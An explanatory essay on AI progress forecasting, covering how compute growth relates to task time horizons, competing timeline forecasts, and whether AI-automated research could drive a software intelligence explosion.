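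1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms.
2. In the long run, growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E. Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
3. Growth of the horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A), where γ is the return to effective compute.

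If companies keep splitting their research compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. At that value, a hundredfold rise in effective compute would multiply the horizon by about eight, for example from 12 hours to 97. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple reason for such a relation. If a task's steps are independent, halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon, and error rates tend to fall as a power of compute. METR's results for GPT-5 showed that real failures aren't independent in this way, so this argument supports the general shape of the curve more than any exact value of γ.

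To check the relation, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 percent after they corrected for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. But they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. The same framework implies software progress of 3.5 times a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 37 times.

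This check covers only the effect of training compute. The model also assumes a link between experiments and software progress, and the forecast depends on that assumption. Suppose compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year. If software keeps improving threefold a year regardless, growth in effective compute falls by 28 percent on a logarithmic scale. In the model, where software progress slows too, it falls by half. If compute stayed flat, software in the model would still improve, but its percentage growth rate would shrink toward zero. Past trends can't easily show whether the assumption is right, because compute, research staff and software all grew together.

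Whitfill and colleagues tested a version in which progress also depends on the number of researchers. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long agreements to restrain AI could last, instead assumes in its main calibration that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for research. Four times the compute therefore doubles the pace. Because the pace depends on the amount of compute rather than its growth, a company whose compute stays flat keeps advancing at the same speed, even before counting any help from more capable AI. So two reasonable-looking models lead to opposite conclusions about whether progress would fade if companies stopped adding chips.

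### How long the delays could be

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. Compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They extended the 2029–2030 rate beyond 2030 and assumed that chips keep improving as before.

On this path, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80 percent horizon is shorter today, so more of the growth needed to reach one month happens after compute slows.

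If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer. When the forecasting model includes diminishing returns, the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. Their assumption about experiments also rules out an acceleration driven by software alone.

There are good reasons to expect some slowdown. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's supply of AI compute has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, partly because a large chip industry already existed and could switch from video game hardware to AI. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using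 it. It also puts the growth of OpenAI's compute stock at 2.2-fold a year in dollars. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

### What later evidence says about the model

The paper assumes that time horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of the faster growth would make horizons about ten times as long as the old rate would have. That is roughly two extra years of progress at the old rate, without faster growth in compute costs. The Indian Express reported that METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up.

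Horizon growth therefore isn't strictly proportional to compute growth. But in all of these cases, software progress sped up while compute kept growing, so they don't show what happens when compute growth slows. Companies with less compute for experiments might not have found the same improvements. Developers also can't repeat the early growth of reinforcement learning, when scaling it up took little compute.

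*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that AI would reach a time horizon of one month on programming work at the end of 2027 if horizons double every four months, and at the end of 2029 if they double every seven. On the faster trend, AI would reach that horizon before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, at least at 50 percent reliability.

### Rates that make a forecast too short

One easy mistake in using the formula is to count scale-dependent gains twice. In the last row of the table, known methods contributed a factor of two each year because compute was growing. If a forecaster measures the return to compute on modern models, their steeper curve already includes that factor, so multiplying fourfold compute growth by the full threefold software progress counts it again. Removing the factor of two leaves software progress of 1.5 times a year. The correct rate is then 4 ×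 1.5, or sixfold a year, and a hundredfold rise takes 2.6 years instead of 1.9.

Using a catch-up rate to forecast frontier progress causes a larger error. If compute stayed flat, a hundredfold rise in effective compute would take only 1.7 years at the MIRI analysis's median rate of 16-fold a year, compared with 4.2 years at threefold a year. But catch-up rates include gains from distillation, which can't take a leader past its own best model.

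Forecasters make a similar error if they treat falling prices as growth in effective compute. If the cost of an answer falls 13-fold a year, they would predict a hundredfold rise in effective compute in 1.8 years, even if no company trains a better model in that time.

### First appearance and wide access

Price declines belong in a separate forecast of how long an ability takes to become cheap after it first appears. Suppose an AI system can complete a research project for $1 million. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the average rate Epoch AI measured, the same project will cost about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two.

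In the last column below, the price falls faster at first, as Epoch AI found. The assumed quarterly fall shrinks evenly from 66 to 32 percent over two years and then stays at 32 percent.

| Time since first appearance | Steady 13-fold fall | Fall that slows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 year | $77,000 | $26,000 |
| 2 years | $5,900 | $2,800 |
| 3 years | $460 | $590 |
| 4 years | $35 | $130 |

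The slowing path is cheaper for the first two years and more expensive later. On both paths, the cost drops below $1,000 after about 2.7 years. If the ability needs a hundredfold rise in effective compute, it would first appear after 1.9 years in the fast case and cost under $1,000 after about 4.6 years. With flat compute and threefold software progress, those times become 4.2 and 6.9 years. These price trends are based on short questions, so the cost of a long research project could follow a different trend.

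Slower compute growth would directly delay the first date. Its effect on the second is less certain, because developers can still distil a strong model into smaller ones once it exists, so wide access could catch up with a slower-moving frontier. But if fewer experiments also mean fewer software improvements, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, prices would probably fall more slowly too.

### How the dated forecasts treat compute

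The AI Futures Project has brought its forecast dates forward several times. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had added a simpler method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that speedup at twofold, guessed that the excess over one doubles every five months, and expected an Automated Coder when the speedup reaches 20-fold. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

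That calculation doesn't include compute. It assumes that whatever has driven the trend will continue, so a compute slowdown would have to be represented by a longer doubling time. The group's full model includes compute, human labour and AI's help with research. It treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, and Eli Lifland thinks this probably makes his forecasts a little too early.

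In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected the growth of training compute and human labour to slow. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, this gives the forecasts a long tail, because if a milestone doesn't arrive soon, the remaining progress has to happen in years when compute and labour are growing more slowly.

If the group's November forecast is right, there is little time for slower compute growth to matter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their forecast mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, under even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance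 of so large an effect by November was less than 4 percent. A model that missed this so recently isn't strong support for a precise date, and the group calls its explanation of the miss highly preliminary.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave about a 15 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029, down from 25 percent earlier that year. Its author was reluctant to extrapolate four years ahead, partly because compute growth would probably start slowing around then. Unlike the November forecast, this forecast predates the evidence from Anthropic.

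The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. These dates combine many people's judgements, so they don't follow from any single assumption about compute or software. The panel's stricter definition of AGI explains part of the gap with the AI Futures Project, but probably not as much as two decades.

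Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, partly because reinforcement learning and long reasoning require a lot of compute, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but that it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in that conclusion.

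## Whether AI-driven research could replace growth in compute

If companies stop adding chips, further progress has to come from software. AI systems already do part of the research that improves software, and some researchers expect them eventually to do all of it. Better systems would then find better algorithms and data, which would produce still better systems. If this loop kept speeding up with no new hardware, it would be a software intelligence explosion.

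When AI systems do AI research, even a gain that only makes an existing ability cheaper can raise the frontier. A company that halves the compute needed to run its best model can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and those copies can work on the next model.

### When the loop speeds up

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what happens once AI can do every task in AI research. They estimate that a company with enough compute to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

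Their simplified example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company knows how to run the researcher with half the compute, so the same chips can run two. How soon the next doubling comes depends on how many papers it takes. The table shows one case where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and another where it takes 1.5 times as many.

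| AI researchers | Papers needed (3× each time) | Time | Papers needed (1.5× each time) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress fades. In the second, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the total time stays under eight months however many doublings there are. Physical limits would eventually end this process, but nobody knows how soon.

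Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Since the workforce has also doubled,

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The two cases in the table correspond to r values of about 0.63 and 1.7.

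Software could improve rapidly even with r below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months before slowing further.

### Estimating r from human research

Forecasters can estimate r today by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research has grown:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

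Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year. With threefold annual software progress, r is the ratio of the logarithms of the two rates, log(3) / log(2.4), or 1.25.

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, also lists earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues for chess, by Davidson and Houlden for computer vision, and by Ho and Whitfill for computer vision and language models:

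| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so they are compatible with either outcome. The result also depends on what counts as research input, because research requires compute for experiments as well as staff. If research input had grown fourfold a year, roughly as fast as training compute, threefold software progress a year would give an r of only 0.8.

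In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that estimates of r need two corrections, one upward and one downward. The upward correction replaces the threefold rate with his best guess of tenfold. He expects this to raise r several-fold, although the formula above gives only about a doubling, from 1.25 to 2.6. The downward correction is needed because part of the measured progress depended on larger training runs, which fixed hardware wouldn't allow.

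The earlier illustration of flat compute shows how the corrections combine. If growing compute contributed a factor of two each year, researchers contributed only a factor of 1.5 to the threefold gain, and r falls to 0.46. If the true gain was tenfold, they contributed a factor of five, and r is 1.8.

Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, though still possible. He gives about a 15 percent chance to an extreme version in which software improves 100,000-fold in a year. He doesn't rule it out partly because better data may depend less on scale than better algorithms do. Automated researchers might make a lot of progress just by building better training environments.

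### Correcting for larger training runs

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that how much scale inflates r depends on how companies measure their progress. If a company measured the gain from a scale-dependent method only after its training runs had grown a thousandfold, it would greatly overstate what researchers could achieve with fixed hardware.

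A company makes a smaller mistake if it compares each new model with the previous one. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It can measure the gain from the 2026 methods on the new model, or on a smaller model trained with those methods and 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | Measured on the new model | Measured at the old compute |
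|---|---|---|
| Compute used with 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute that 2025 methods would need | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |
| Natural logarithm of the gain | 1.20 | 0.92 |

The second measurement is the right one for an explosion with fixed hardware. Its logarithm is about a quarter smaller, which makes r about a quarter smaller too. An estimated r of 1.25 would fall to 0.95, just below the threshold, while an estimate of 2.6 would fall to 2.0 and stay above it.

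Davidson calls the effect small because he guesses that companies measure their progress this way every few months. Compute grows little in that time. If the company in his example measured three times a year, and the gains built up evenly, the error would be about a tenth instead of a quarter.

Davidson had considered a much larger effect in September. His *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r and could "very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion. Neither figure comes from a measurement.

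The November calculation also covers only existing methods, which researchers found while their compute was growing. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discussed a related problem in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Breakthroughs such as the Transformer show their advantage only at large scale, so automated researchers with little compute for experiments could miss the next one.

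Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data for this comparison, namely the scaling curve of last year's methods and the performance of this year's methods at last year's compute. Estimating r also requires knowing how much research input grew. In November 2026, OpenAI published how its pre-training perplexity, another way of expressing loss, had improved over time, and it called on other companies to do the same, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Such figures help with estimating r only if they separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

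### Compute for experiments

A shortage of compute for testing ideas could also limit the loop. Economists describe limits of this kind with a formula such as

pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both relative to today. The more negative ρ is, the harder it is for labour to make up for missing compute. If ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1, even unlimited labour raises the pace only to (½)^(−5), or 32 times today's. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar ceiling of about 30. With ρ at −1, the ceiling would be just 2.

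A 30-fold ceiling on the speedup would still allow many years of progress in one year. But once the pace came close to that ceiling, more or better AI researchers would hardly raise it, and diminishing returns would begin to slow progress.

### Whether training data would slow the loop

Part of past software progress came from better data, much of it produced by people. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion. AI research involves skills such as designing experiments and running huge computing clusters, and much of what people know about them has never been written down, so even a more efficient learning method would have no record of it to learn from.

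Collecting it would take time. Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He suspects that AI developers would need months of recordings to begin with, and that the first attempt to use them would fail. Such delays could add several years to the process.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for leading AI companies. Some of these environments teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Designing them takes experts in attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

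This problem affects mathematics and programming less because a program can check the answers. Dwarkesh Patel thinks much of AI research is similar. According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now. For work in general, though, he suspects that models will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

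Davidson replies in the September essay that AI has to become good at AI research before the loop begins, but doesn't have to learn every other job. That research happens inside the company, where developers can see what goes wrong and create suitable exercises. The improved AI could then invent a learning method that needs as little data as a person does. He argues that learning methods transfer well between subjects even though trained models don't. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero can learn either game. With an efficient enough method, 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in a job.

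Davidson accepts that data would slow the loop in two ways. First, developers can now improve their data by collecting more from human experts, but an AI that is better than those experts will have to produce better data itself, which takes compute. Second, models learned current techniques from millions of human-written explanations and examples, which new techniques will lack. An AI could therefore match people on current techniques but do worse than them on those it has just invented.

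Davidson expects both problems to slow every step, but he still expects each step to be shorter than the last. In the second case of the table, making every step 50 percent longer gives doubling times of 3, 2.25, 1.7 months and so on. The total rises from 8 months to 12, but progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

This works only if the handicap stays about the same. If it grew by half with each doubling because good data became harder to make, each doubling would take 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, times as long as the last, and progress would slow. Davidson argues that every new technique faces roughly the same shortage of examples, but he has no measurements to support this.

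Davidson and Reed disagree less about what happens before the loop starts. Davidson agrees that the need for training data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, particularly if models remain bad at applying what they learn in one environment to another. The hardest skills to train may be those with little data, such as judging which research ideas are promising.

### How strong the loop is now

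Using a single r assumes that many weak researchers are equivalent to one excellent one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is based on the share of research tasks AI can do. Both returns have to exceed 1 for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

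For efficiency, Tadepalli combines estimates of how fast the compute for a given task falls, mainly the compute needed to run a model, and gets about 2.5-fold a year. He divides this rate by the growth in research staff to get a return of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This makes the fall in compute needed for existing abilities central to whether AI can speed up its own progress.

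For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that vary all of the inputs, an explosion occurs 49 percent of the time, but Tadepalli stresses that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as a probability. Better measurements of efficiency progress would help most, because an explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where that progress is slowest and in 85 percent of the fifth where it is fastest.

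The capability figure may be too optimistic because it is based on the assumption that an AI model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. In OpenAI's internal data, which Naam discusses in a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, the company's models succeeded without human help only 86 percent of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Tadepalli's model also does not account for any shortage of compute for training and experiments.

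Naam puts the loop's strength much lower. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts it at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is break-even. He thinks diminishing returns affect every step and would remain even if AI did all of the research. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the company's research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

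More AI copies may help less than the simple models assume. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel. The agents solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows. If copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than human colleagues do, an r estimated from human research is too high for AI copies. Naam acknowledges that there is little experimental data.

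In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. According to Tadepalli, their approach needs fewer assumptions than his but can make less use of historical data. If they are right that the loop is strengthening, a value below break-even today doesn't rule out an explosion later.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. Noahpinion reports that they found each unit of AI progress required more research spending than the last. Using an economic model of the loop, they conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but rising costs alone don't rule one out. In the table of AI researchers, each doubling needs more papers than the last, even in the case that accelerates.

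### Replies to METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed gave both sides new evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, and a moderate reason to think an explosion would follow. He divides the loop into three links:

- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate rise in capability seems to have added a lot of useful labour, so he now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before.
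- **From labour to total research effort.** AI labour roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute. He takes this to rule out the strictest views of that limit, but a shortage could still appear later.
- **From research effort to better models.** Some of the recent speed-up came from new opportunities such as reinforcement learning, which suggests that research effort produces more progress than he had thought.

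The evidence for the middle link is weaker than it looks. If AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, it contributed a speed-up of about 1.7 times instead of 2. The formula with ρ at −1 caps the speed-up at 2, so 1.7 is still possible. Anthropic's compute also kept growing during the study, so the study didn't observe research with fixed hardware. METR's finding of no clear bottlenecks ahead is hard to check because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

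Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's role should put more weight on the last link, because something else must then have made research more productive. But that other cause could have been a one-time gain that automated researchers couldn't repeat with fixed hardware, like the early growth of reinforcement learning, which took little compute.
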